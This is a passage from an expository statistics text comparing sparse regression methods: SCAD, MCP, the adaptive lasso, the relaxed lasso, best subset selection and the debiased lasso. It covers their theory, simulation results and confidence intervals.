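The constant $a$ must exceed 2, and most users set it to 3.7, a value that Fan and Li chose by a Bayesian argument. Zhang's minimax concave penalty, MCP, has a slope that begins to fall immediately:

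$$p'_{\text{MCP}}(t) = \max(\lambda - t/\gamma,\, 0).$$

MCP often uses $\gamma = 3$. Once the slope reaches zero, the penalty stays at $(a+1)\lambda^2/2$ for SCAD and $\gamma\lambda^2/2$ for MCP. Large coefficients therefore all receive the same penalty regardless of their size, as they do under L0.

Solving $z - b = p'(b)$ turns these slopes into thresholding rules. Both penalties set estimates below $\lambda$ to zero. For larger positive $z$, MCP gives $(z-\lambda)/(1-1/\gamma)$ up to $\gamma\lambda$ and leaves $z$ unchanged beyond that. SCAD matches the lasso up to $2\lambda$, gives $[(a-1)z - a\lambda]/(a-2)$ up to $a\lambda$, and then also leaves $z$ unchanged. With $\lambda=1$, $a = 3.7$ and $\gamma=3$, the results are:

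| Least-squares estimate $z$ | Lasso | SCAD | MCP | Hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.59 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

SCAD and MCP estimates are zero at the threshold and equal $z$ where shrinkage stops, so somewhere in between they must rise faster than $z$. An MCP estimate rises by 1.5 for each unit of $z$ across this range, and a SCAD estimate rises by 1.59 when $z$ is between 2 and 3.7, so noise in $z$ changes the estimate more than it would in least squares. Lowering MCP's $\gamma$ shortens the range and makes the rise steeper. At $\gamma = 1$ MCP becomes hard thresholding, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the lasso.

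Without shrinkage, the residual contains no signal from the true variables that irrelevant variables could fit. In the earlier example with four true effects of 5, the lasso always selected the irrelevant fifth variable. MCP with $\lambda=1$ can keep all four coefficients at 5, which leaves a residual of zero, so the fifth variable is not selected. Zhang proves more generally that MCP can select the right variables without the irrepresentable condition that the lasso needs.

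SCAD and MCP did much better than the lasso in the same simulation by Zhang in which the lasso needed different penalties for selection and for accuracy. With $\lambda = 0.188\sigma$ and 20 true effects, the lasso found exactly the right variables in 9% of runs, SCAD in 62% and MCP in 87%. The average squared error of the coefficients was 0.83 for the lasso, 0.48 for SCAD and 0.16 for MCP. With 40 true effects and the same $\lambda$, the lasso never found the right set, while MCP found it in 81% of runs.

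### The oracle property

An oracle, in this setting, is a hypothetical analyst who knows which effects are zero and runs least squares on the remaining variables. An estimator has the oracle property if, as the sample grows, the probability that it selects exactly the true variables tends to one and its estimates of their effects have the same limiting distribution as the oracle's. Fan and Li proved that SCAD has this property, and wrote that such estimators work "as well as if the correct submodel were known".

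For a fixed number of variables, SCAD needs $\lambda \to 0$ and $\sqrt{n}\,\lambda \to \infty$. The first condition ensures that any fixed effect eventually exceeds $a\lambda$, where the shrinkage stops. The second makes $\lambda$ grow relative to the standard error, which excludes irrelevant variables. The lasso cannot achieve both aims with a single $\lambda$. *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) recounts Fan and Li's conjecture that the lasso lacks the oracle property.

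This argument assumes that each true effect has a fixed size while $\lambda$ falls below it. In a real dataset, the smallest true effect must already be large enough. Zhang's explanation of why MCP works requires every true effect to exceed $\gamma\lambda$, with $\lambda$ at least $\sigma\sqrt{2\log p/n}$. For 1000 variables and $\gamma=3$, that is about 11 standard errors. An effect of 6 standard errors fails this condition, even though a test of that variable alone would easily detect it.

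No method can select variables reliably without some minimum effect size. Zhang proves that if the smallest effect is only $c$ times $\sigma\sqrt{2\log p/n}$, every selection method has a worst-case failure probability of at least about $1-4c^2$ when there are many irrelevant variables. This bound is 75% at $c = 1/4$ but falls to zero at $c = 1/2$, and MCP's guarantee requires effects much larger than that. The guarantee may require larger effects than MCP needs in practice. In the simulation above, $\gamma\lambda$ averaged about $0.506\sigma$, slightly more than the true effects of $0.5\sigma$, and MCP still did well.

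Other simulations show how much data the oracle property can require. *Rethinking Hard Thresholding Pursuit* (2025) simulated between 300 and 1300 observations of 2000 variables, 30 of which had effects between 1 and 5 in absolute value. At the smaller sample sizes, SCAD and MCP tuned by cross-validation had much larger errors than the oracle.

### The uniformity objection

Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, argue that the oracle property is misleading at any sample size. The property holds for each fixed set of effects, but how large a sample it needs to be accurate depends on those effects. However large the sample, the estimator still does badly for some effects.

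They compare SCAD to an old counterexample by Joseph Hodges. To estimate the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, Hodges' estimator takes the sample average if its absolute value exceeds $n^{-1/4}$, and otherwise returns zero. For any fixed mean, including zero, it is at least as good as the average once the sample is large enough. But with 10,000 observations, the threshold is 0.1 and the standard error of the average is 0.01. If the true mean is 0.05, the estimator almost always returns zero, and its squared error is 25 times that of the average. With a million observations and a true mean at half the new threshold, the ratio is 250.

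Leeb and Pötscher prove that every estimator that reliably identifies zero effects has this problem. If all effects are zero, such an estimator almost always returns zero. If one variable instead has an effect of $s/\sqrt{n}$, about $s$ standard errors, the data are still similar enough that the probability of returning zero tends to one. The estimator is then wrong by about $s$ standard errors. Since $s$ can be any number, the estimator's worst-case error in standard errors grows without limit, while that of least squares stays bounded.

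The theorem also covers L0 selection with the BIC, whose penalty per variable grows with $\log n$. The problem therefore comes from reliable selection itself rather than from relaxation error, and would remain if the discrete objective were solved exactly.

Fan and Li tested SCAD on eight variables, three with effects of 3, 1.5 and 2 and five with no effect. Leeb and Pötscher repeated this simulation but replaced the five zeros with small effects of equal size. SCAD clearly beat least squares when these five effects were exactly zero. When they were small but not negligible, SCAD's error at its worst was about twice that of least squares with 60 observations and about three times with 960. When Leeb and Pötscher instead kept $\lambda$ in proportion to the standard error, the factor stayed near two at every sample size, but SCAD no longer identified the zeros with a probability tending to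 one.

Analysts still set $\lambda$ by the oracle conditions. *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (2026) uses $\lambda = n^{-1/4}$ for SCAD because it satisfies both conditions. This is Hodges' threshold, and at 10,000 observations with unit noise it removes effects of up to about ten standard errors. That may be acceptable for finding a few strong causes, but probably not for estimating weak effects accurately, where Leeb and Pötscher advise shrinking estimates without forcing them to zero.

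### Local minima

An objective with a non-convex penalty can still be convex, because the upward curvature of the squared error can outweigh the penalty's downward curvature. The slope of MCP falls at a rate of $1/\gamma$, and that of SCAD at a rate of up to $1/(a-1)$. The objective is convex if the curvature of the squared error exceeds the relevant rate in every direction.

The "minimax" in MCP's name means that it minimizes the maximum rate at which the penalty's slope falls. A slope that falls from $\lambda$ to zero over a distance of $\gamma\lambda$ must fall at an average rate of $1/\gamma$. MCP's slope falls at that rate throughout, so no other penalty with the same endpoints has a smaller maximum rate. SCAD's slope stays at $\lambda$ at first and then has to fall faster.

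For two variables with correlation $\rho$, the smallest curvature of the squared error is $1-|\rho|$. With $\gamma = 3$, the MCP objective is therefore convex if $|\rho| < 0.67$. When there are more variables than observations, the squared error is flat in some directions, so the objective cannot be convex everywhere.

Suppose one variable has an effect of 5, another has no effect, their correlation is 0.9 and there is no noise. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma=3$, the best MCP solution gives the first variable a coefficient of 5 and the second a coefficient of 0, for a total objective of 1.5. But giving the first variable 0 and the second 4.5 is also a local minimum, with an objective of 3.875. The irrelevant variable explains most of the outcome, so the covariance between the true variable and the residual is only $5(1-0.9^2) = 0.95$. This is just below the entry threshold of 1, so an algorithm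 that starts near this solution stays there.

Cuntrera, Augugliaro and Muggeo (2022), in *The CDF penalty*, list the risk of stopping at a local minimum among the drawbacks of SCAD and MCP, and observe that both are still less widely used than convex penalties. Zou and Li (2008) point out in their *Rejoinder* that the early proofs showed only that some local minimum has the oracle property, which doesn't help an analyst find that minimum.

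### Solving a series of lassos

Zou and Li (2008), in *One-step sparse estimates in nonconcave penalized likelihood models*, proposed an algorithm called local linear approximation. It starts from a current estimate $b^{(0)}$ and replaces the penalty on each coefficient with the tangent line at that estimate. The next estimate then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - Xb\rVert^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j |b_j|, \qquad w_j = p'(|b_j^{(0)}|).$$

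This is a lasso in which each variable has its own weight. For SCAD and MCP, the weight is $\lambda$ for a variable whose current estimate is zero and zero for one whose estimate is large, so large estimates don't shrink. The tangent line lies above the penalty and touches it at the current estimate, so no step can raise the true objective. Zou and Li prove that no other convex function with these two properties is closer to the penalty.

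If the algorithm starts with every coefficient at zero, all the weights equal $\lambda$ and its first step is the ordinary lasso. In the two-variable example, the lasso gives the true variable a coefficient of 4 and the other a coefficient of 0. The MCP slope at 4 is zero, so the second step removes the penalty on the true variable and reaches the best solution, 5 and 0. If the algorithm started at the bad local minimum, it would stay there. The lasso is a useful starting point because it has no bad local minima of its own.

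Zou and Li suggest stopping after one step from a good initial estimate. When the number of variables is fixed, one step from least squares is enough for the oracle property. They tested this in 1000 runs, each with 50 observations and 12 variables, three of which had true effects. One-step SCAD selected exactly the right variables in 77% of runs, compared with 68% for an older algorithm for the full SCAD objective and 58% for an exhaustive search using the BIC. In logistic regression the order reversed, with 57% for one-step SCAD, 71% for the older algorithm and 80% for the exhaustive search.

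### When every solution is close enough

Loh and Wainwright (2013), in *Regularized M-estimators with Nonconvexity*, took a different approach and asked how bad a local minimum can be. Their theorem covers every stationary point, meaning any point at which an algorithm that follows the slope could stop. Let $\beta$ be the true coefficients, $k$ the number that are nonzero, $\mu$ the penalty's downward curvature ($1/\gamma$ for MCP, $1/(a-1)$ for SCAD) and $\alpha$ the upward curvature of the loss in the directions that matter for sparse solutions. If $\tfrac34\mu < \alpha$, every stationary point $\tilde\beta$ satisfies

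$$\lVert\tilde\beta - \beta\rVert \le \frac{6\lambda\sqrt{k}}{4\alpha - 3\mu}.$$

The theorem also requires a large enough sample, a suitable $\lambda$ and a limit on the total size of the coefficients. In a simulated logistic regression with SCAD, different starting points led to different solutions, but all were about equally close to the true coefficients.

The curvature condition fails in the example with a correlation of 0.9, because $\alpha$ (0.1) is less than $\tfrac34\mu$ (0.25). Loh and Wainwright report that solutions can remain good when the condition fails slightly but deteriorate when $\alpha$ is much smaller than $\mu$. The usual $a=3.7$ satisfies the condition for uncorrelated variables.

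Even when it applies, the theorem is weaker than the oracle property. The L1 penalty also meets its assumptions, and the bound is of the same order as the known bounds for the lasso. Local minima are therefore roughly no worse than a lasso fit, but the theorem does not guarantee that they have the right variables or unshrunken effects. Zhang proves a stronger result for the solution an algorithm finds by starting with no variables and following the solution as $\lambda$ falls. This result requires the objective to be convex only when restricted to small sets of variables, which is possible even when variables outnumber observations.

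### The adaptive lasso

Zou's adaptive lasso gets a similar result by solving only convex problems. It first estimates each coefficient by ordinary regression, giving $\tilde\beta_j$, then fits a second regression with an L1 penalty whose weight on coefficient $j$ is $\lambda/|\tilde\beta_j|^\nu$, for some $\nu>0$. Coefficients with large first estimates therefore shrink less. Zou shows that the lasso algorithm also solves this second problem and that the resulting estimator has the oracle property.

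When the variables are uncorrelated and $\nu = 1$, the rule for positive $z$ is $\max(z - \lambda/z,\, 0)$. With $\lambda=1$, the five estimates in the table become 0, 0.83, 1.5, 2.67 and 4.8. The shrinkage decreases as the effect grows but never reaches zero.

The weights allow $\lambda$ to fall faster than the standard error. The first estimate of an irrelevant variable's coefficient is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, so its weight is about $\lambda\sqrt{n}$, whereas the weight on a true effect settles near $\lambda/|\beta_j|$. If $\sqrt{n}\,\lambda \to 0$ and $n\lambda\to\infty$, the bias on true effects becomes negligible compared with the noise, while the penalty on irrelevant variables still grows relative to the noise.

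This is consistent with the impossibility argument, which concerns a fixed penalty, because the weights here depend on the data. With $\nu=1$, they are the slopes of the non-convex penalty $\lambda\log|b|$, so the adaptive lasso is a single step of local linear approximation for that penalty. In Zou and Li's simulation with 50 observations, this version found the right variables in 56% of runs, compared with 77% for one-step SCAD.

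The adaptive lasso's results also depend heavily on the first estimate. Least squares has no unique solution when variables outnumber observations, so analysts often start from the lasso instead. But a first estimate of zero gives an infinite weight, so a true variable that the lasso missed can never enter the model. Fan and Lv note that SCAD and MCP avoid this problem because their weight at zero is only $\lambda$.

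### The second tuning parameter

SCAD and MCP also require a choice of $a$ or $\gamma$, and the default can perform poorly. In the 2008 comment, Zhang simulated 100 observations of 300 variables, 15 of which had true effects of at least 1, with a noise standard deviation of 1 and $\lambda = 0.34$. The lasso never found exactly the right set of variables. MCP with $\gamma=2.7$ found it in 86% of runs, but SCAD with $a=3.7$ found it in only 32%.

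The difference is consistent with the requirement on the smallest effect. SCAD shrinks coefficients as large as $3.7\times 0.34 = 1.25$, which includes some of the true ones, while MCP shrinks only those below 0.91. Lowering $a$ to 2.5 raised SCAD's success rate to 79% but increased the number of steps the algorithm needed from 60 to 115.

*A Short Note of Comparison between Convex and Non-convex Penalized Likelihood* (Du, 2025) compares the lasso, SCAD and MCP on 200 simulated observations of 1000 variables, ten of which had an effect of 1. The lasso's coefficient error was lowest at $\lambda=0.12$, where it selected far more than ten variables. It selected the right number only when $\lambda$ exceeded 0.35, and its error was then high. SCAD and MCP could select the right number with low error, but they took longer to converge, averaging 86 and 92 seconds against 31 for the lasso.

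The advantage is smaller when the analyst only needs the true variables to enter before the irrelevant ones. Cuntrera and colleagues compared SCAD and MCP with their own penalty, including a version that closely approximates the lasso. They simulated 50 observations of 100 variables, ten of them with effects between 2 and 2.5, and followed each method over all values of $\lambda$. They scored each method by the area under the curve that plots the share of true variables found against the share of irrelevant ones admitted, where 1 is perfect. The other methods' scores differed from MCP's by less than 0.06.

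## Relaxed lasso and exact subset selection: when shrinkage helps

SCAD and MCP avoid shrinkage by changing the penalty. A simpler repair keeps the lasso for choosing the variables and then undoes some of the shrinkage. Let $\hat\beta^{\text{lasso}}$ be the lasso fit at some $\lambda$, and let $\hat\beta^{\text{LS}}$ be a least-squares refit on only the variables that the lasso selected, with zeros for the rest. The relaxed lasso is the weighted average

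$$\hat\beta^{\text{relax}} = \gamma\,\hat\beta^{\text{lasso}} + (1-\gamma)\,\hat\beta^{\text{LS}}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

Suppose the variables are uncorrelated, $\lambda = 1$ and a least-squares estimate is 5. The lasso gives 4, the refit gives 5, and averaging them with equal weights gives 4.5. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) adapted this simplified form of the relaxed lasso from a 2007 proposal by Nicolai Meinshausen. If the variables are correlated, the formula multiplies the whole shrinkage term $\lambda C_S^{-1}s$ by $\gamma$, the weight on the lasso. So $\gamma$ controls how much of the shrinkage remains, while $\lambda$ still determines which variables enter.

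In the earlier example with 1000 uncorrelated variables and 20 strong effects, a full refit ($\gamma = 0$) at the high $\lambda$ reduces the lasso's expected squared error from 296 to 23. The L0 penalty has the same error, because soft thresholding followed by a full refit is hard thresholding.

At the lower $\lambda$ that gave the lasso its best predictions, the same refit restores the coefficients of the 84 irrelevant variables to full size and raises the error from 104 to about 410. Bertsimas and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with 500 observations and 100 variables, where a plain refit on the lasso's chosen variables predicted worse than the lasso itself. An analyst therefore has to choose $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ together, usually by prediction error on held-out data.

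No value of $\gamma$ can add a variable that the lasso missed. In the earlier example with four true effects of 5 and an irrelevant fifth variable, the lasso at $\lambda = 5$ selects only the irrelevant variable and gives it a coefficient of 1. The refit raises that coefficient to 6 and leaves the four true ones at zero. At a small $\lambda$ all five variables are in the model, and without noise the refit would correctly give the fifth a coefficient of zero. With noise, the refit would give it a random nonzero coefficient, and the false discoveries on the lasso path stay in the model after a refit for the same reason.

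### Solving the discrete problem

Best subset selection doesn't depend on the lasso's choices. It looks for the coefficients with the smallest squared error among all those with at most $k$ nonzero entries. Bertsimas and colleagues wrote this as a mixed-integer optimization problem, in which some unknowns are continuous and others must be whole numbers:

$$\min_{b,\,v}\ \tfrac12\lVert y - Xb\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |b_j| \le M v_j,\quad v_j \in \{0,1\},\quad \sum_j v_j \le k.$$

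If $v_j$ is 0, coefficient $j$ must be zero, and if $v_j$ is 1, the coefficient can take any value up to a limit $M$ in absolute value. $M$ must be at least as large as the largest absolute coefficient in the best solution, or the limit excludes that solution, but a needlessly large $M$ slows the search.

If the switches could take fractional values, the smallest value that permits $b_j$ would be $|b_j|/M$, and the limit on their sum would become $\sum_j |b_j| \le Mk$, which gives a lasso with a cap on each coefficient. A solver starts from a convex relaxation of this kind and tightens it by branch and bound. It picks a variable and splits the problem into two branches, with that variable's switch set to 0 in one and 1 in the other. Relaxing the remaining switches gives a lower bound on the objective of every subset in a branch. As *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for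 Sparse Linear Models* (2026) explains, the solver can discard a branch once this bound exceeds the objective of the best subset found so far. When the lowest remaining bound meets that objective, the solver has proved that no better subset exists.

Solvers and computers together became 450 billion times faster at mixed-integer optimization between 1991 and 2015, according to the published abstract of Bertsimas and colleagues. Their method also starts from a good guess, found by taking gradient steps and keeping only the $k$ largest coefficients after each one. Most of the remaining time goes into proving that a subset is optimal. On a diabetes dataset with 350 observations and 64 variables, the solver found the best subsets of six and seven variables within seconds but needed 10 to 20 minutes to prove they were the best. With 50 or 100 observations of 1000 to 2000 variables, it found near-optimal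 subsets in minutes and took hours to prove optimality.

Bertsimas and colleagues compared best subset selection with the lasso, choosing the tuning parameters of both on separate validation data. With 500 observations of 100 correlated variables, ten of them relevant, best subset selection predicted better than the lasso and selected far fewer variables. A version of MCP was its closest competitor and predicted slightly better in a few cases. With 30 observations of 1000 uncorrelated variables and five equal effects, all the methods predicted about equally well, and the lasso was the most accurate at the highest noise level. Best subset selection still selected the fewest variables.

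### How strong is the signal?

These comparisons depend on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the variance of the part of the outcome that the variables determine, divided by the variance of the noise. A model can explain at most $\text{SNR}/(1+\text{SNR})$ of the outcome's variance, which is 20% for an SNR of 0.25, 50% for an SNR of 1 and 86% for an SNR of 6.

Hastie and colleagues noted that Bertsimas and colleagues had simulated signal-to-noise ratios between about 2 and 10. In their experience, models of noisy observational data rarely explain half of the variance. They suggested that 20% may be more typical, and that 2% would be a great success for financial returns. They therefore repeated the comparison at ten ratios from 0.05 to 6, with three levels of correlation, four patterns of true effects, and four problem sizes ranging from 100 observations of 10 variables to 100 observations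 of 1000. They tuned each method on a validation set as large as the training set and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

They measured accuracy in three related ways. Relative risk is the squared error in predicting the noise-free outcome, divided by the error of a model with no variables. Relative test error is the squared error on new observations divided by the noise variance, so a perfect model scores 1. The third is the proportion of variance explained. They also counted the nonzero coefficients.

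The lasso predicted better than best subset selection when the noise was high, but worse when it was low. When five adjacent variables had true effects and neighboring variables had a correlation of 0.35, the two methods had equal test error at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 1.22 for 100 observations of 10 variables, and about 0.42 for 500 observations of 100 variables. With 1000 variables and at most 100 observations, best subset selection often did no better than the lasso even at an SNR of 6. The relaxed lasso matched or beat every other method in nearly all settings. It also selected about as few variables as best subset selection, except when the signal was weak.

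The results for 1000 variables are the least certain, because Hastie and colleagues allowed the solver only three minutes per subset size. It proved optimality for an average of 1.61 out of 50 sizes, including the trivial one-variable case. Best subset's shortfall may therefore be partly due to the solver failing to find the optimum. With 10 variables, the solver needed only 3.43 seconds for all sizes combined, so the time limit can't explain the lasso's advantage at low SNR there. The published version, *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?* (2020), is slightly more cautious about the relaxed lasso, describing it as performing "nearly as well as best subset" at high SNR.

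Mazumder (2020), in *Discussion of "Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?"*, disputed the claim that strong signals are rare. Mazumder, who had worked on the original study with Bertsimas and King, cited marketing and retail applications in which models explain 70% to over 90% of the variance. Mazumder added that SNR alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is. At an SNR of 6, the lasso explains about 84% of the variance with 200 observations of 100 variables, but only about 2% with 20 observations of 1000. Hastie and colleagues accepted both points in their 2020 *Rejoinder*, but replied that in many high-SNR problems, such as image classification, analysts would rarely use a linear model.

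### Why the exact optimum can predict worse

The expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat\beta-\beta)^2 = \big(\mathbb{E}\hat\beta - \beta\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta).$$

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. Shrinkage adds bias but reduces variance, so it can lower the total.

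The table compares the lasso and the L0 penalty on 100 uncorrelated variables, ten of which have true effects of equal size. Each method uses the threshold with the lowest expected error. Effects are in standard errors and total errors in squared standard errors.

| Size of true effects | Rule | Expected squared error | True variables found | Irrelevant variables admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lasso | 26 | 7 | 15 |
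| 2 | L0 penalty | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Lasso | 33 | 10 | 23 |
| 6 | L0 penalty | 12 | 10 | 0.1 |

With 500 observations, the two effect sizes correspond to SNRs of 0.08 and 0.72. When the effects are strong, a high threshold separates them from the noise, and the lasso's bias adds error unnecessarily. The best L0 rule selects nothing when the effects are weak. A threshold of 2 would select half of the true variables, but also about four irrelevant ones. An irrelevant variable is selected only if its estimate is extreme by chance, so keeping these four at full size adds about 24 to the error. The lasso with the same threshold selects the same four variables but subtracts 2 from the size of each estimate, so they add only about 1.

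In this setting, the relaxed lasso is the ordinary lasso at $\gamma = 1$ and the L0 rule at $\gamma = 0$, so with ideal tuning it does at least as well as the better of the two at either effect size. This helps explain its results in the simulations.

Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017), in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage*, give an extreme case. When no variable has any effect, the subset of size $k$ that fits the sample best is also the one whose refit predicts worst, because it fits only noise. For example, with 100 uncorrelated irrelevant variables, a variable chosen in advance would add 1 squared standard error to the expected error, while the best-fitting variable adds about 7.7.

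Statisticians measure this effect with effective degrees of freedom, which describe how closely a model's fitted values follow the noise in the outcome. Hastie and colleagues note that for the lasso this number equals the expected number of selected variables, because shrinkage offsets the extra fitting to noise caused by searching for them. For best subset selection of size $k$, it can be much larger than $k$. In the example with 100 irrelevant variables, a best subset of size one has 7.7 degrees of freedom.

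The discrete objective is itself a proxy here. It measures fit to the sample, but the analyst wants low error $J$ on new data. In the table's weak-signal case, the lasso has a lower $J$ than the exact L0 solution, so the relaxation error is negative.

### Subset selection with added shrinkage

Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu's remedy is to keep the exact limit on the number of variables and add a separate penalty on their size:

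$$\min_b\ \tfrac12\lVert y-Xb\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert b\rVert_q \quad\text{subject to at most } k \text{ nonzero coefficients.}$$

With $q=1$ the added term is the L1 penalty, and with $q=2$ it is the length of the coefficient vector, as in ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives best subset selection, and setting $k$ to the number of variables gives the lasso or ridge regression. Like the relaxed lasso, this method has one parameter for selection and another for shrinkage, but it isn't limited to the variables the lasso selects.

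Mazumder and colleagues illustrate subset selection with shrinkage using 40 observations of 60 variables, five of them relevant. When the signal was strong, the best value of the shrinkage penalty $\lambda$ was close to zero, and the method behaved like best subset selection. When the signal was weak, it predicted about as well as the better of the lasso and ridge regression. It also used fewer variables than the lasso, whose best models averaged between 10.6 and 19.9.

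In later simulations that Mazumder reports, subset selection with a ridge penalty predicted better than the relaxed lasso under both correlation patterns tested, though the relaxed lasso was sometimes sparser at the lowest SNRs. The subset selection fits came from L0Learn, a program that finds good subsets quickly by changing a few variables at a time but does not prove that they are optimal.

### Prediction or selection

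For prediction, removing all of the bias is worthwhile only when the signal is strong for the amount of data, and even then the gain can be small. Hastie and colleagues found little difference in the proportion of variance explained by the lasso, the relaxed lasso, best subset selection and a greedy search that adds one variable at a time. In Mazumder's comparison on Amazon reviews, with 2500 observations of about 175,000 variables, the lasso had a squared error of 0.0511 with 256 variables, and L0Learn with a ridge penalty had 0.0518 with 37. If only the predictions matter, there is little reason to run an exact search. In Hastie and colleagues' simulations with 500 observations and 100 variables, the relaxed lasso took 0.009 seconds for a full set of solutions, and best subset selection took about two hours. Since the relaxed lasso can also keep the shrinkage where it helps, it seems the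 better default.

Results on gene data are similar. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, classified 72 leukemia patients by the activity of 7129 genes. Averaged over the two types of leukemia, the relaxed lasso was right 93% of the time with about 25 genes, the lasso 92% with 33, and MCP 91% with 19. On 85 brain tumors and 22,283 genes, the lasso was right 79% of the time with 36 genes and the relaxed lasso 78% with 22. The differences in accuracy are about as large as their standard errors, but a laboratory that has to follow up every gene would prefer the shorter lists.

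Removing the bias helps most with variable selection, provided that the signal is strong enough. In Mazumder's simulations, all the methods predicted about equally well at very high SNRs, but only some selected exactly the right variables. Subset selection, with or without a ridge penalty, did so from an SNR of about 6 when the correlation between variables decreased with distance. When every pair had a correlation of 0.4, it needed an SNR of about 100. The lasso and the relaxed lasso failed to select exactly the right variables in both cases, as expected if the lasso had already included false ones.

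With weaker signals the advantage can reverse. Hastie and colleagues report in their *Rejoinder* that the relaxed lasso admitted far fewer false variables than the lasso and, at low SNR, still found more of the true ones than best subset selection. Strong correlation between variables also hurts best subset selection. Chang and Chen reran the 2017 design and scored selection by F1, which combines the share of selected variables that are true with the share of true variables found, and equals 1 for a perfect selection. With 100 observations of 10 variables, adjacent true effects and an SNR of 1.22, the F1 of best subset selection fell from about 0.9 to 0.75 as the correlation between neighbors rose from 0.35 to 0.7. Better optimization could not have prevented this, because the search over 10 variables is exact and the sample contained too little information to tell neighboring variables apart.

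Computing time is becoming a weaker objection to exact selection. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods* (2026) presents a fast way to compute the lower bounds for linear and logistic regression. The method was often ten to a hundred times faster than the commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK on problems they could finish, and it proved optimality on larger problems where they ran out of time. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) speeds up the search by processing many branches in parallel on graphics processors.

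A proof of optimality applies only to the fit on the sample used. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the best subset can be unstable when variables are strongly correlated, and that the method does not account for the uncertainty that selection adds. Ordinary confidence intervals assume the variables were fixed in advance, so they tend to be too narrow when computed after the search.

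## The debiased lasso: correcting estimates for confidence intervals

Analysts often need a confidence interval to judge how far an estimate could be from the truth. A 95% interval is computed so that it would contain the true effect in 95% of repeated samples. If an estimate is unbiased and normally distributed, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of it, but the lasso's estimates are biased and not normally distributed.

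In the earlier example with 1000 uncorrelated variables, the lasso's bias on a strong effect was 3.72 standard errors, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors around the estimate contains the true effect only about 4% of the time. If the true effect is 2 standard errors, the lasso returns exactly zero in 96% of samples. Nearly all of these estimates are wrong by the same amount, so they vary little and can look precise.

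A wider margin would not solve this, because the right width depends on the unknown effect. Van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2013), in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*, note that this dependence persists in large samples and also undermines the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by refitting the model to artificial samples. When they simulated data with three true effects and applied a bootstrap based on the adaptive lasso, its 95% intervals contained the true effects between 31% and 85% of the time, depending on the setting. For variables with no effect, the intervals had almost no width.

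### Why refitting does not help

Refitting by least squares removes the shrinkage from the selected coefficients, but it reuses the data used to select those variables. In the example, if an irrelevant variable passes the threshold of 3.72 standard errors, its refitted interval starts at least 1.76 standard errors from zero, so it never contains the true value of zero. A variable with an effect of 2 standard errors is selected in about 4% of samples, and its interval then contains the true effect only 41% of the time, because the noise that lifted the estimate over the threshold also makes it too large.

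If the lasso misses a true variable, the refit also assigns part of its effect to the selected variables that are correlated with it. Zhang and Zhang (2011), in *Confidence Intervals for Low-Dimensional Parameters in High-Dimensional Linear Models*, explain that the usual justification for refitting requires every true effect to be large enough for reliable selection. They call this condition "seldom supported by either the data or the underlying science" when weak effects may be present.

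### Adding back what the penalty removed

The debiased lasso corrects the estimates without relying on the selection. Its formula follows from the lasso's conditions for a minimum, which in matrix form are

$$\frac1n X^\top(y - X\hat\beta) = \lambda\kappa.$$

Here $\kappa_j$ is the sign of $\hat\beta_j$ if that coefficient is nonzero, and otherwise lies between $-1$ and $1$. Let $C = X^\top X/n$ be the sample correlation matrix, and suppose that $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. Substituting this for $y$ gives

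$$C(\hat\beta - \beta) = \frac1n X^\top\varepsilon - \lambda\kappa.$$

If $C$ has an inverse, multiplying by it shows that the penalty shifts the estimates by $-\lambda C^{-1}\kappa$. The analyst can compute this shift, because $\lambda\kappa$ is just the left side of the first equation. Adding it back gives the least-squares estimate. When there are more variables than observations, $C$ has no inverse, so the debiased lasso uses an approximate one, $\Theta$:

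$$\hat b = \hat\beta + \frac1n\,\Theta X^\top(y - X\hat\beta).$$

For uncorrelated variables, $\Theta$ is the identity matrix, and the correction adds each variable's covariance with the residual. This removes the bias, but the estimates are no longer sparse. With $\lambda=1$, soft thresholding turned a least-squares estimate of 5 into 4 and left a covariance of 1, so the correction restores 5. It turned 0.8 into 0 and left a covariance of 0.8, so the correction restores 0.8 too.

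This makes the corrected estimates a poor choice for estimating all the coefficients at once. In the example with 1000 variables and 20 strong effects, each corrected coefficient has an expected squared error of 1 squared standard error, so the total is 1000, compared with 104 for the lasso tuned for accuracy. Zhang and Zhang intend the method mainly for a few coefficients chosen in advance, such as the effect of a treatment in a clinical trial or of education on income.

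An analyst who wants a sparse model can set the small corrected estimates back to zero. Zhang and Zhang prove that, with a suitable threshold, this will with high probability keep all sufficiently strong effects and exclude variables with no effect, even if many other effects are weak. In their simulations, the thresholded estimates had less than half the lasso's average error in the easiest setting (0.36 against 0.85) but a larger error in the hardest (1.26 against 1.08).

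### How good the approximate inverse must be

The error of the corrected estimate has two parts:

$$\hat b - \beta = \frac1n\Theta X^\top\varepsilon - (\Theta C - I)(\hat\beta - \beta).$$

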